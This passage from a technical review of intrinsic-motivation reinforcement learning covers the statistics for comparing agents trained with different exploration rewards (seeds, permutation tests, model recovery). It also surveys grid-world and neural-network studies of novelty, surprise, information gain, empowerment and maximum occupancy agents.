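3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
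4. Measure its accuracy on the test trajectories.
5. Compare this accuracy with the results of guessing.

On 100 test trajectories, a classifier that guesses has an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 58% is significant at the 5% level. A classifier with a true accuracy of 60% would reach significance in about 64% of tests with 100 trajectories and 89% of tests with 200, according to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's approximate formula. The trajectories that a classifier labels correctly and most confidently show where the behaviours differ. An accuracy near 50% is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might have found a difference.

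These figures assume that the test trajectories are independent, but a hundred trajectories from one trained agent are alike in ways specific to that agent. If an agent appears in both training and test data, the classifier can score well by recognising individual agents, even if the rewards make no difference. Holding out whole seeds prevents this but leaves far fewer independent test cases. This is a serious drawback because classifier tests are poorly suited to small data sets, as *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) notes.

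### Comparing rewards with seeds

To interpret the distance between two agents trained with different rewards, researchers need to know how far apart agents with the same reward can be. Suppose a novelty agent divides its visits to four rooms as (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), and a surprise agent divides them as (0.1, 0.1, 0.7, 0.1). The total variation distance between them is (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.45 + 0.15)/2 = 0.45. If a second surprise agent, trained with a different seed, divides its visits as (0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), its distance from the first surprise agent is 0.40, so 0.45 is only slightly more than a change of seed can produce. If agents with the same reward usually differed by only 0.05, a distance of 0.45 would be strong evidence that the reward affects behaviour.

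Averaging visits across agents before comparing them can hide a real difference. Suppose four surprise agents each spend 70% of their time in one room and 10% in each of the other three, and the seed determines which room each agent visits most, with a different room for each. Their average is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), the same as for novelty agents that divide their time equally. Yet each surprise agent is at distance 0.45 from every novelty agent and 0.60 from every other surprise agent.

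*Why2Speak* (2026) compared a reward that favoured accuracy with one that favoured faithful reasoning, neither of them intrinsic. On a measure of behavioural dependence, the three accuracy runs scored 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, and the three faithfulness runs scored 0.080, 0.110 and 0.063. Every run differed significantly from its own controls. However, the effect was negative in one accuracy run and positive in the other two, and the variation between runs was larger than the difference between the rewards.

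A permutation test turns the comparison into a p-value. For behavioural distances, a suitable statistic is the average distance between agents with different rewards minus the average distance between agents with the same reward. The researcher reassigns the reward labels among the agents in every possible way and recalculates the statistic each time. The p-value is the share of all assignments, including the real one, that give a statistic at least as large as the one from the real assignment. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) note in *AdaStop* that this test controls the rate of false alarms at any sample size, without assuming that results follow a bell curve.

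With three seeds per reward, there are 20 ways to assign the two reward labels. Swapping the labels leaves the statistic unchanged because distances are symmetric, so every value occurs at least twice. The p-value therefore cannot be below 2/20, however different the two groups are.

| Seeds per reward | Ways to assign the labels | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 2/20 = 0.10 |
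| 4 | 70 | 2/70 ≈ 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 2/252 ≈ 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 2/924 ≈ 0.002 |

For the *Why2Speak* scores, a natural statistic is the size of the difference between the two averages, which is 0.056. Ten of the 20 assignments give a difference at least that large, so p = 0.5.

Comparing more rewards can require more seeds per reward, because the significance threshold becomes stricter. Four rewards make six pairs, so the Bonferroni correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six, giving 0.0083. Five seeds per reward can just produce a p-value below this. Five rewards make ten pairs and lower the threshold to 0.005, which is too strict for five seeds per reward. The Holm correction is less strict overall, but it applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value.

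*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of random rewards for language models, is an example of careful current practice. It counts each training seed as one independent case and warns against treating 200 test questions as if they were 200 seeds. It applies the Holm correction within seven groups of tests and reports a further correction over all 290 tests. It compares pairs of runs that share a seed, using a permutation test that flips the sign of each pair's difference. Pairing can remove some chance variation, but five pairs have only 32 sign patterns, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06.

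### How many seeds are enough

Five seeds can be enough to give a small p-value, but a test with so few will often miss a real difference. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to calculate the number needed from the size of the difference and the variation between runs. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), language models' scores varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. With that much variation, researchers need 16 seeds per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 points. Halving the difference quadruples the number of seeds needed, so a difference of 3 points takes 44 seeds per method and one of 2 points takes about 99.

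Most studies use only a few runs per method. Mathieu and colleagues surveyed papers from a major machine-learning conference in 2022 and found 18 that used tasks from the physics simulator MuJoCo. Eleven of these used three to five runs per method, and only three used more than ten.

Small samples can also make results look more certain than they are. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, trained every method with 20 seeds on eight tasks. The 95% confidence interval extended about 90% either side of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and shrank little with more seeds. On two tasks the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first runs happened to have similar scores.

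Rare failures are easy to miss when an experiment has few runs. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, tested a standard algorithm that failed badly in about 5% of runs on one task. At that rate, ten runs have a 60% chance of including no failures, and it took about 30 runs to estimate average performance well on this task. They conclude that five runs are almost always too few for strong claims and that even 30 can be too few when results are very skewed.

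They also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval describes uncertainty about the average and shrinks towards zero with more runs, while a tolerance interval describes the range that contains, say, 90% of agents and does not shrink to zero. Tolerance intervals are more useful for judging whether an observer could tell two rewards apart from one agent's behaviour. With enough seeds, two averages can differ significantly even if the ranges of individual agents overlap almost completely.

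Some statistics, such as the interquartile mean, can leave out the agents that matter for this question. The interquartile mean drops the highest and lowest quarters of the runs, which makes the average more stable. But if one reward occasionally produces an agent that stays in a corner forever, that is part of how the reward affects behaviour. For averages, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends bootstrap intervals, which come from repeatedly drawing new samples, with replacement, from the completed runs.

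AdaStop, a method by Mathieu and colleagues, adds runs in batches to reduce the number needed. After each batch, it runs a permutation test with a threshold adjusted for repeated testing, and it stops early if the difference is clear. Five runs each were enough to separate two algorithms on one simulated robot, but the same pair remained indistinguishable on another after 30 runs each.

### Keeping everything else equal

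If two agents differ in more than their rewards, a difference in their behaviour may have another cause. Kayal and colleagues gave all their agents the same learning algorithm, the same network for choosing actions and 40 million frames of experience. Some differences were unavoidable. The surprise and skill-discovery rewards needed extra networks, and the skill-discovery agents spent their first 25 million frames without any task reward.

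Training is divided into episodes, each a separate run from start to finish. Patterson and colleagues advise setting the training budget in steps rather than episodes, because one agent might explore for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finishes in 100. They also warn against ending episodes too early, because the agent then returns to the start and escapes any place where it was stuck. In a study of behaviour, this would hide an agent's tendency to settle in one room.

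Tuning can affect scores more than the choice of method. In *CRAX*, lowering one shared setting from 0.3 to 0.1 raised three methods' scores on one task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put them ahead of a fourth. A researcher who tuned only a favourite method could therefore reverse the ranking. Trying more settings for one method than for another is also unfair, because the best of 100 noisy results will usually look better than the best of two, even if all the settings are equally good. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the settings first, then testing them on new seeds.

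Agents without a task have no obvious score to tune them for. If researchers tune every agent for coverage, they push all of them towards the same behaviour and may remove the difference they are looking for. They could instead tune each agent by how well it collects its own intrinsic reward.

The scale of the intrinsic reward needs the same care, as does its weight when agents also have a task reward. Kayal and colleagues used the best-performing weight for each method, taken from earlier work or from their own search. This is a fair way to compare task performance, but it doesn't show whether the agents would behave differently at other weights.

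Comparing trained agents with one that acts at random shows how much of their behaviour comes from the layout of the world. In a small open room, random steps soon reach every square, so full coverage there is not evidence that the reward had an effect. Kayal and colleagues used a different baseline, the same learning algorithm without an intrinsic reward, which isolates what the intrinsic reward adds to the task reward. A random baseline also helps to detect failed training. If two trained agents both behave like the random one, they may be similar only because neither has learned anything.

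Tests need more than one environment because in some, such as the earlier world of identical dead ends, two different rewards produce the same behaviour. Even with all these controls, a difference in behaviour may come from how a researcher programmed a reward rather than from its formula. This problem also arises with neural-network agents.

### Model recovery

Researchers sometimes want to identify the reward behind a recorded behaviour. Before trusting such an analysis, they can test it on simulated agents whose rewards they know, which is called model recovery. *Behavior Pattern Recognition using A New Representation Model* (2013) describes an early, related test. It used grid-world agents built from two known reward functions, with random noise added to each agent's reward, and recorded their trajectories. Methods that first estimated each agent's reward from its behaviour and then classified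 the estimates did better than methods that classified simple features of the actions, particularly when the trajectories were few and short.

A confusion matrix displays the results, with a row for each true reward and a column for each reward that the analysis named. In this invented example, researchers simulated 100 agents with each of three rewards:

| True reward | Named novelty | Named surprise | Named information gain |
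|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 90 | 4 | 6 |
| Surprise | 5 | 55 | 40 |
| Information gain | 5 | 35 | 60 |

Each row shows how often the analysis correctly identifies agents with one reward. It identifies 90% of the novelty agents but only 55% of the surprise agents, while guessing would identify 33%. Each column shows how often a label is correct. Of the 94 agents labelled as surprise agents, 55 (59%) had that reward. The analysis rarely confuses novelty with the other two rewards, so it can support the claim that an agent is not seeking novelty. It provides much weaker evidence that an agent is seeking surprise rather than information gain.

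The columns also depend on how common each kind of agent is. In a group of 10 surprise agents and 100 information-gain agents, the same error rates would lead the analysis to label about 5.5 of the surprise agents and 35 of the information-gain agents as surprise agents, so only 14% of its "surprise" labels would be correct.

Good recovery shows only that the analysis works on agents like the simulated ones. Real agents may choose more randomly or learn more slowly. They may also have a reward that is not on the list, and the analysis will still select one from the list. These limits matter most when researchers apply the method to animals and people.

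### Tests in unfamiliar environments

Agents that look alike in training may behave differently in situations they have never met. In Galozy (2026), in *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation*, similarity depends on a set of probes. A probe is an interaction that gives the agent some information. Afterwards, the researcher presents a fixed observation and records the probability of each action. The distance between two policies is

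d = max Σ |R₁(a|p) − R₂(a|p)|,

where R₁ and R₂ are the two policies' average probabilities of action a after probe p. The sum runs over actions and the maximum over probes. The distance is 0 if the policies respond identically to every probe and 2 if, after some probe, they have no action in common.

Galozy's grid world has two goals, only one of which gives a reward in any episode. A "probing" policy takes a detour to find out which, while a "shortcut" policy always heads for the usual goal. The shortcut policy earned a high return when the usual goal gave the reward in 90% of episodes. When it did so in only 10%, the shortcut policy's return fell sharply, while the probing policy's return remained stable. When the information shows that the reward is at the usual goal, both policies go there, so the distance between the policies is 0. When it shows that the reward is at the other goal,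 they head for opposite goals and the distance is 2. A researcher who tested only the first case would wrongly conclude that the two policies were equivalent.

Galozy also trained neural-network agents until they responded reliably to such information, then continued training with one of the two cases appearing in only 2% of episodes. The distance between an agent's responses to the two cases fell from above 1.9 to an average of 1.37 over ten seeds. The return in the common case stayed close to its best, so it did not reveal the change in behaviour.

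Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents with unfamiliar combinations of objects. They trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on two goals in succession. An agent that seeks red objects and one that seeks crosses behave the same when the goal is a red cross, but a maze with a red diamond and a black cross can show the difference. Brown and Young tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, with 100 episodes per pair, and recorded which object it reached first.

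The choices were far from random. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, scaled so that the agent chooses an object 73% of the time over one that scores 1 point lower. In 89.73% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually influenced the choices more than colour did, and preferences from the first goal often persisted after training on the second. Brown and Young trained only one seed per agent, so the patterns across many agents are more reliable than any one agent's preferences.

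Neither study used intrinsic rewards, but the same approach can be applied to them. Researchers could train surprise and information-gain agents in a world of predictable rooms, where both rewards fade, and then open a door to a room with random outcomes. If they freeze the agents' policies, behaviour in the new room depends on how the networks respond to inputs absent from training, which may vary greatly between seeds. If the agents continue to learn, only the surprise agents should stay in the new room.

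## Simulations in small worlds with exact models

An agent in a world of a hundred states can count every transition it sees and plan from those counts, without a neural network. Researchers can therefore give several agents the same memory, planning method and world, and change only the reward. Gruaz and colleagues did this with six intrinsic rewards in thousands of computer-generated worlds.

### Generating the worlds

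Their program builds a world in three steps. It first lays out a maze of single states, with more or fewer forks depending on a setting called the branching rate. It then picks some of these states at random and expands each into a room, which is a small grid of states. Finally, it gives each room one of four types:

- A **sink** room has extra one-way connections leading in from elsewhere, so it is easy to enter and hard to escape. Some video games have the same structure, because every death returns the player to the start.
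- A **source** room has extra one-way connections leading out to distant places, like an airport.
- In a **stochastic** room, an action can take the agent to a random neighbouring state instead of the one it chose.
- A **neutral** room has none of these features.

The main worlds had 100 states, with 16 in each of four rooms and 36 in the corridors. Gruaz and colleagues defined five classes of world. Neutral worlds had only neutral rooms, while sink, source and stochastic worlds each had one room of the type they were named after. Mixed worlds had one room of each type. Each sink or source room had 50 extra connections.

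### How the agents learn and choose

The agents start with no knowledge of the world and estimate its transition probabilities as

P̂(s′|s,a) = (C(s,a,s′) + 1/N) / (C(s,a) + 1),

where C(s,a) counts how often the agent has taken action a in state s, C(s,a,s′) counts how often this led to s′, and N is the number of states. With 100 states, the agent expects an untried action to lead to each state with a probability of 1%. After one try, it gives the outcome it saw a probability of 50.5%. After ten tries with the same outcome, this rises to 91%.

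After every step, the agent updates its Q-values and chooses its next action by the e^(βQ) rule. The discount factor is about 0.986, so a reward 50 steps away counts for half as much as an immediate one. The maximum occupancy agent's reward depends on its own action probabilities, so it computes the best probabilities directly instead of using the e^(βQ) rule.

Five of the rewards are familiar from earlier sections: novelty, surprise, information gain, naive empowerment and the maximum occupancy principle. The sixth, successor-predecessor intrinsic exploration, is

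R(s,s′) = M(s,s′) − Σ M(x,s′),

where M(x,s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ by an agent starting at x, and the sum runs over all states x. The first term cancels the part of the sum for the present state s. What remains is a penalty for states that are easy to reach from everywhere else, so the reward favours isolated places and the bottlenecks that lead to them.

Gruaz and colleagues ran each agent for 2,000 steps in 50 worlds of each class and added an agent that acted at random. Their names for the three scores mentioned earlier are state discovery, model accuracy and uniform state visitation.

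They chose β separately for each of the 90 combinations of reward, measure and class, using runs of 500 steps. A poor score is therefore unlikely to result from a badly chosen β. But the novelty agent scored on discovery may have acted with a different degree of randomness from the one scored on model accuracy. The rankings thus compare each reward at its best on each measure and do not describe one fixed agent per reward.

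### Rankings that depend on the world

In neutral worlds, agents seeking novelty, surprise or information gain discovered new states at nearly the same rate. A researcher who used only these worlds and this measure might conclude that the three rewards were interchangeable.

In sink worlds, the novelty agents discovered states fastest. Agents seeking surprise or information gain try every available action, and many of those actions lead back to the sink. In source worlds, the same habit helped them build accurate models, because an agent has to keep returning to the source room to learn where its many exits lead. Novelty agents revisit states less often, and their models were less accurate.

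Stochastic worlds most clearly affected uniform visitation. Surprise and maximum occupancy agents did badly on this measure in those worlds because they tended to stay in the random room. Across all five classes, novelty agents visited states most evenly. Naive empowerment agents performed poorly in every class.

Gruaz and colleagues tested how far the layout alone could change the ranking by varying one feature at a time in a world with a four-state sink room and 96 other states. The 96 states form a line at a branching rate of 0 and a tree at a rate of 1. Novelty and successor-predecessor agents were among the best on the line but among the worst at discovery and model accuracy in the tree. At a fork, a novelty agent may take a known route to a rarely visited state and leave another branch untried.

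Adding connections to the sink had the opposite effect, generally helping novelty and successor-predecessor agents relative to the others. In the line world with 100 such connections, for example, an agent that tries every action once is slowed because it must fall into the sink at least 100 times and make its way back along the line each time. Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that novelty was the main drive of human exploration in a world much like this one. Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating that experiment in a branching world, where novelty is a poorer strategy.

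*Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation* describes a similar reversal between two grids of 100 squares.

The 2026 paper uses one grid where the agent must catch randomly moving butterflies and another where it must find the exit of a fixed maze. A reward for avoiding surprise works well in the butterfly grid, while a reward for prediction error makes the agent chase random motion. In the maze, an agent rewarded for avoiding surprise can stand still, and a reward for information gain works better.

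Gruaz and colleagues then widened the test to 135 classes by combining the original five with three branching rates, three numbers of rooms and three room sizes. On average, information gain did best on discovery and model accuracy, and novelty did best on uniform visitation. They rescaled the scores within each class so that the best reward scored 0 and the worst scored 1. A class where all the agents nearly tied therefore counts as much as one where their scores differed widely.

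They also tested a weighted sum of the two leading rewards, α·(information gain) + (1−α)·(novelty). With α at 0.5 or 0.75, the mixture almost always did about as well as the best single reward on all three measures, and occasionally did better. Judging by the formulas, fixed weights can probably work throughout a run because information gain shrinks quickly as the agent learns. The first try of an action gains about 0.65, but the tenth try with the same outcome gains only about 0.0005. Once the agent knows the world, only the novelty part still affects its choices, and this keeps its visits even.

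The same pattern appeared when Gruaz and colleagues hid a task reward in the world. Information-gain agents did best when the reward was present from the start, and also when it appeared after 2,000 steps and the agent learned its location. Novelty agents found the reward fastest when it appeared late and unannounced.

### Where the agents spend their time

Performance scores give only indirect evidence about behaviour, so Gruaz and colleagues also measured the share of time each agent spent in each room of 50 mixed worlds over 10,000 steps. They set β according to the scale of each reward instead of tuning it for performance. In a second version, they gave the agents the true transition probabilities from the start, which shows where each reward leads an agent when there is nothing left to learn.

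| Reward | While learning | With the true model |
|---|---|---|
| None (random actions) | Mostly in the sink room | Mostly in the sink room |
| Novelty | Soon visits all states almost equally | Almost equal visits |
| Successor-predecessor | Approaches equal visits more slowly | Close to equal visits |
| Surprise | Explores, then spends much of its time in the stochastic room | Favours the stochastic room |
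| Maximum occupancy | Similar to surprise, but slightly more random | Favours random outcomes and places with many actions |
| Information gain | Explores widely, then drifts towards random behaviour | Acts at random |
| Naive empowerment | Stays in familiar places, usually the sink room | Mostly in the source room |

An agent that visited every state equally often would spend 16% of its time in each room and 36% in the corridors. Novelty agents came close to this, while surprise agents favoured one room and well-informed empowerment agents favoured another. These are large differences between agents that differ only in their reward.

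Some agents are still easy to confuse at particular moments. A random agent, an empowerment agent that is still learning and an information-gain agent that has finished learning can all spend most of their time in the sink room. An observer who started watching only then would not know that the information-gain agent had explored the whole world and the empowerment agent had not.

The shares are also averages over 50 worlds. They show that agents with different rewards behave differently on average, but Gruaz and colleagues did not report how often a single agent's reward could be identified from its behaviour. Measuring that would require the model-recovery test described earlier. Mixed worlds also favour a positive result because they contain separate rooms that attract agents with different rewards. Differences can be much smaller in other worlds, as the near-tie on discovery in neutral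 worlds shows. This kind of design is useful for experiments on people, and Modirshanechi and colleagues built a 61-state world with a stochastic region for that purpose.

Similar reward signals can also lead to different behaviour. Gruaz and colleagues had a random agent wander through the mixed worlds and calculated all six rewards at every step. While the agent was learning about the world, surprise, information gain and maximum occupancy all had pairwise correlations of at least 0.87. Yet agents trained on surprise end up in different places from agents trained on information gain, because only surprise stays high for familiar actions with random outcomes. A random agent takes such actions too rarely for them to lower the correlation much.

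### Why empowerment agents stay put

Naive empowerment produced the largest change between the two versions of the experiment because the agent gives an estimate of zero to any state where it hasn't tried any actions. Suppose a state has four actions that reliably lead to four different states. After one try of each action, the estimate rises from 0 to 0.64 nats. After ten tries of each, it is 1.24, close to the true value of ln 4, or 1.39.

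Familiar places therefore look better the more the agent uses them, and planning does not prevent this. The agent expects an untried action to lead to any of the 100 states with equal probability, and early on most of those states have an estimated empowerment of 0. An action that leads back to a familiar place looks better, so the agent rarely gets the experience that would correct its estimates.

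Gruaz and colleagues point out that most earlier work on empowerment gave agents the true transition probabilities or a good estimate of them, and used empowerment to guide agents to places where they have control. Some later researchers used it for exploration, but they changed the reward so that it resembled a mixture of empowerment and information gain.

*From Curiosity to Competence* describes the same trap in the grid of lava, ice and walls. The agents also learned transition counts, but they always took the action with the highest estimated value. Over five runs of 10,000 steps, empowerment agents stayed in their starting state and never died. Information-gain agents discovered the most states but died often, because they sometimes slid into lava while testing the ice. Agents rewarded with the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once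 they learned they could not control their movements there.

Because the lava kills agents, an observer can tell the empowerment agents from the information-gain agents just by counting deaths. In a world without death, the observer might need a long record to distinguish thorough from cautious exploration. But the death count could not distinguish empowerment from any other reason for standing still.

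### Agents that foresee their own learning

The agents in these studies plan as if their current rewards would never change. For example, a novelty agent planning a long route does not account for a room becoming less novel while the agent is in it. Its behaviour therefore reflects both the reward and this simplification.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, removed the shortcut by working out mathematically which policies earn the most intrinsic reward. Their main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent permanently chooses one of two modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring and then turns off a display. Play mode keeps on the display, which responds to button presses with digits and random colours according to a rule the agent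 already knows.

The best policies for surprise and empowerment always choose play mode, as do the best policies for a count-based novelty reward over at least 64 steps. This is because the display keeps producing unpredictable colours, gives the agent control over the digits and shows a variety of symbols. The best policy for information gain chooses inspection at any discount factor below 1. The opening choice therefore distinguishes information gain from the other three rewards, but not those three from one another.

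The preference for inspection depends on discounting. Under the starting beliefs that Viteri and colleagues chose, there are 2 bits to learn about the alarm. Inspection gives 1 bit immediately, but an agent that skips it will still gain 2 bits on average by watching the alarm for long enough. Without discounting, all policies have the same total information gain, so the agent has no reason to prefer inspection.

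The way a reward measures a change in beliefs can matter just as much. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time. Information gain favours the first option, by 4 bits to 3. The second option is better if the reward is the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible worlds, because learning all four bits at once gives 1.875, while learning three bits separately gives 1 each, for a total of 3.

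These results describe ideal agents, and Viteri and colleagues did not test whether a learning algorithm would find the same policies.

### Maximum occupancy and its rivals

The maximum occupancy agents of Gruaz and colleagues behaved much like surprise agents, but this partly reflects how they set the reward's weights. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, define the reward as

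R = −α log π(a|s) − β log p(s′|s,a).

The weight α controls the reward for varied actions, and β controls the reward for random outcomes. This β is separate from the β in the choice rule. Gruaz and colleagues set both weights to 1, whereas Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues set β to 0 in several of their main simulations. They also gave their agents the true transition probabilities, so the agents had nothing to learn about the world.

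In one simulation, an agent moved through four rooms with a food source in a corner of each. Every step used energy, and an agent that ran out of energy died. The maximum occupancy agent visited all four rooms and, unless the food sources were very small, every location in them. When its energy was low, it headed straight for food. Its formula has no term for food, but the agent has a reason to stay alive because death would end all variety. An agent with a task reward for food spent most of its time near one source, and a random agent died before it had seen much of the world.

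Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues then compared maximum occupancy with empowerment, calculated over five steps, and with expected free energy, which penalises an agent for straying from a chosen distribution of desired states. The empowerment agent moved back and forth between the middle of a room and the food, and the free-energy agent also visited only part of the world.

The rewards also led to different behaviour in a simulated cart with a pole balanced on it. The maximum occupancy agent swung the pole through a wide range of angles, while the empowerment agent kept it nearly upright, where small pushes have the most varied effects. *Empowerment, Free Energy Principle and Maximum Occupancy Principle Compared* also describes empowerment agents as preferring unstable balance points.

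The maximum occupancy agent's more varied actions are weak evidence for the principle as a theory of behaviour, because the principle rewards variety. The choice rules also differed. The empowerment agents moved greedily to the best state within reach, while the maximum occupancy agents planned ahead and chose at random by design. The places the agents visited are more informative, but may also partly reflect these differences.

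The same reward formula can attract an agent to noise or repel it, depending on β and the discount factor. When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made movement in one of the four rooms random, agents spent more time there as β increased but less as the discount factor increased. Far-sighted agents avoided the room because they could not reliably get food there. The worlds of Gruaz and colleagues had no food or death, so nothing in them offset the attraction to noise.

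### When a network has to learn the world

Exact models are possible only when the agent can list the states, so it matters whether these differences persist when a neural network has to learn the world. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested this in a grid of 900 squares. Each square in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 pixels, while squares in the other half showed a random pattern on every visit. The agents all used the same kind of network to predict the patterns and differed only in their rewards.

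Agents rewarded for prediction error had almost completely abandoned the predictable half within a few thousand steps, much as the surprise agents of Gruaz and colleagues had favoured the stochastic room. When the reward was instead prediction error minus the error that a second network predicted would remain after training, agents spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the predictable half, compared with 43% for random agents. The share rose to 95% when Bhaskara and Wang replaced the second network's estimate with the true remaining error.

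They also tested random network distillation, a novelty-like reward, with two kinds of input. When the input was the agent's position, the agents spent 53% of their time in the predictable half. When it was the pixel pattern, they were drawn to the noisy half, where every pattern was new. The formula was the same, but the input determined what counted as novel. Each result is an average over only five seeds, though the gaps are large.

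Maximum occupancy also produced some of the same behaviour in a larger simulation. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained neural networks to control a four-legged body with β set to 0. The maximum occupancy agent walked, jumped and spun, and it travelled much further than an agent with a task reward for staying alive. When they added noise to one half of the area, agents with a higher β spent more time there, but they avoided strong noise because it made them fall.

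The results change more in *From Curiosity to Competence*, which also tested Dreamer, an agent whose neural network learns a compact description of the images it sees. With Dreamer, empowerment agents explored their whole starting room but still did not get through the narrow exit. They stayed in open areas away from walls in worlds without randomness, but roamed continuously to keep control when obstacles moved randomly.

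Information-gain agents became fixated on randomly moving walls, although in theory this reward should fade when there is nothing left to learn. The formula in the Dreamer version helps explain why, because it measures how far the description of the next image differs from the one the network predicted. If the network has learned the odds of a fair coin perfectly, it gives each side a probability of 1/2, and seeing the result raises one of these to 1. The reward is then ln 2 on every toss, the same as for surprise.

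The Dreamer novelty agents had the least varied observations and actions, whereas the novelty agents of Gruaz and colleagues spread their visits most evenly. The Dreamer agents counted visits to the network's descriptions rather than to places. These descriptions kept changing slightly, so an agent could earn novelty reward without going anywhere new. The worlds and choice rules also differed between the two studies, but the novelty formula was nearly the same, so a new definition of the reward cannot explain the contrast.

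## Neural-network agents trained side by side on exploration rewards

An agent that sees images rarely gets exactly the same input twice, so it can't simply count visits as agents in small worlds do. Most such agents train extra networks and compute the intrinsic reward from those networks' errors. Two of these agents may behave differently because their reward formulas differ, or because one agent's extra networks learned better than the other's.

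### Two rewards, step by step

The intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), from *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017), is a form of surprise. It computes the reward for each transition in four steps:

1. An embedding network φ turns the current and next observations into short lists of numbers, called features.
2. An inverse model uses both sets of features to predict which action the agent took. Training on this task pushes φ to keep what the agent's actions affect and to drop the rest, such as clouds drifting past.
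3. A forward model uses the current features and the action to predict the next features.
4. The reward is the squared distance between the predicted and actual features, ‖f(φ(s), a) − φ(s′)‖². If the prediction is (0.5, 0.5) and the true features are (0.2, 0.9), the reward is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25.

The networks then train on the transition, so similar ones usually earn less later.

Random network distillation (RND), introduced by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, does not predict what happens next:

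1. A target network, whose random weights never change, turns the new observation into a list of numbers.
2. A predictor network tries to produce the same numbers from the same observation.
3. The reward is the squared distance between the two outputs.
4. The predictor trains on the observation, which lowers its error on similar ones.

ICM rewards transitions that are hard to predict, while RND rewards unfamiliar observations. If chance decides which of two familiar rooms an agent enters next, only the ICM reward persists, because the transition remains unpredictable.

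### Four rewards on one learner

Kayal and colleagues trained all their agents with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves the policy in small steps. They compared PPO alone with PPO plus one of four intrinsic rewards:

- **State count** gives 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has met the observation during training. The hundredth visit earns 0.1.
- **ICM** gives the prediction error described above.
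- **Policy entropy** rewards the agent for keeping its choice of actions random.
- **DIAYN**, the skill-discovery method, trained ten skills.

The agents faced four MiniGrid tasks. Empty is an open room with the goal in the far corner, and FourRooms has a random start and goal. In RedBlueDoors, the agent must open the red door before the blue one. In DoorKey, it must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with no reward until the end.

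The agent sees only a 7 × 7 patch of squares. In one version of each task, it receives a grid code that uses three numbers per square to give the type, colour and status of the object there. In the other, it receives a 56 × 56 pixel picture of the patch.

With grid codes, the state-count agents learned all four tasks in the fewest frames. ICM agents were slower but also solved DoorKey, which most of the others struggled with. Entropy agents solved the other three tasks, though not in every run. DIAYN agents did worse than PPO alone.

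The agents also moved differently. In maps of their visits, state-count agents covered the grid most evenly, although in DoorKey they often returned to the area around the key. ICM agents covered the grid thoroughly but more slowly. Entropy agents sometimes wandered long after they could have gone straight to the goal, and sometimes got stuck in one region.

Kayal and colleagues also recorded how many frames each agent took to find the task reward for the first and third times. The table gives the averages for DoorKey. The results with codes and with images are not directly comparable, because the grid was 16 × 16 with codes and 8 × 8 with images.

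| Agent | Codes: first | Codes: third | Images: first | Images: third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO alone | 1,242,000 | 3,187,000 | 31,000 | 76,000 |
| State count | 496,000 | 783,000 | 93,000 | 144,000 |
| ICM | 1,089,000 | 1,684,000 | 445,000 | 714,000 |
| Policy entropy | 595,000 | 3,301,000 | 27,000 | 125,000 |
| DIAYN, fine-tuning phase | 2,087,000 | 2,517,000 | never | never |

With grid codes, entropy agents found the first reward sooner than ICM agents but took about twice as long to reach the third. Random actions can lead an agent to the goal without helping it learn to return.

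### What changes with images

With image observations, state count went from being the fastest to being slower than both policy entropy and PPO alone, and its returns were poor on most tasks. Policy entropy agents earned slightly more than the others on DoorKey and FourRooms. Most of the other agents struggled with every task except Empty, and their actions stayed highly random throughout training.

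The state-count reward had also changed. Exact images are too varied to count, so Kayal and colleagues used SimHash to reduce each image to a code of 16 plus or minus signs, then counted the codes. Different views can share a code because only 65,536 are possible, and an irrelevant change in the pixels can produce a new code. Policy entropy depends only on the agent's action probabilities, so it needs no separate network to process the image.

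Kayal and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the difficulty of learning useful features from images. The table supports a more specific reading, that the image results reflect how well agents learn from rewards more than how well they explore. On the image version of DoorKey, state-count agents had found the reward three times within 144,000 frames, and ICM agents within 714,000, out of a budget of 40 million, but neither learned to reach the goal reliably.

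### How far the comparison can be trusted

Kayal and colleagues trained the DIAYN agents on skills first and the task afterwards because DIAYN performed badly when they added its reward to the task reward. This schedule makes it harder to interpret the finding that DIAYN agents had the highest position coverage in three worlds. Coverage adds up over training, and these agents trained for 25 million frames without a goal that could narrow their movement.

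The intrinsic reward weights ranged from 0.0005 for entropy to 0.05 for ICM, and the image experiments reused the weights from the grid-code experiments. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that most methods still use a fixed weight that researchers tune by hand.

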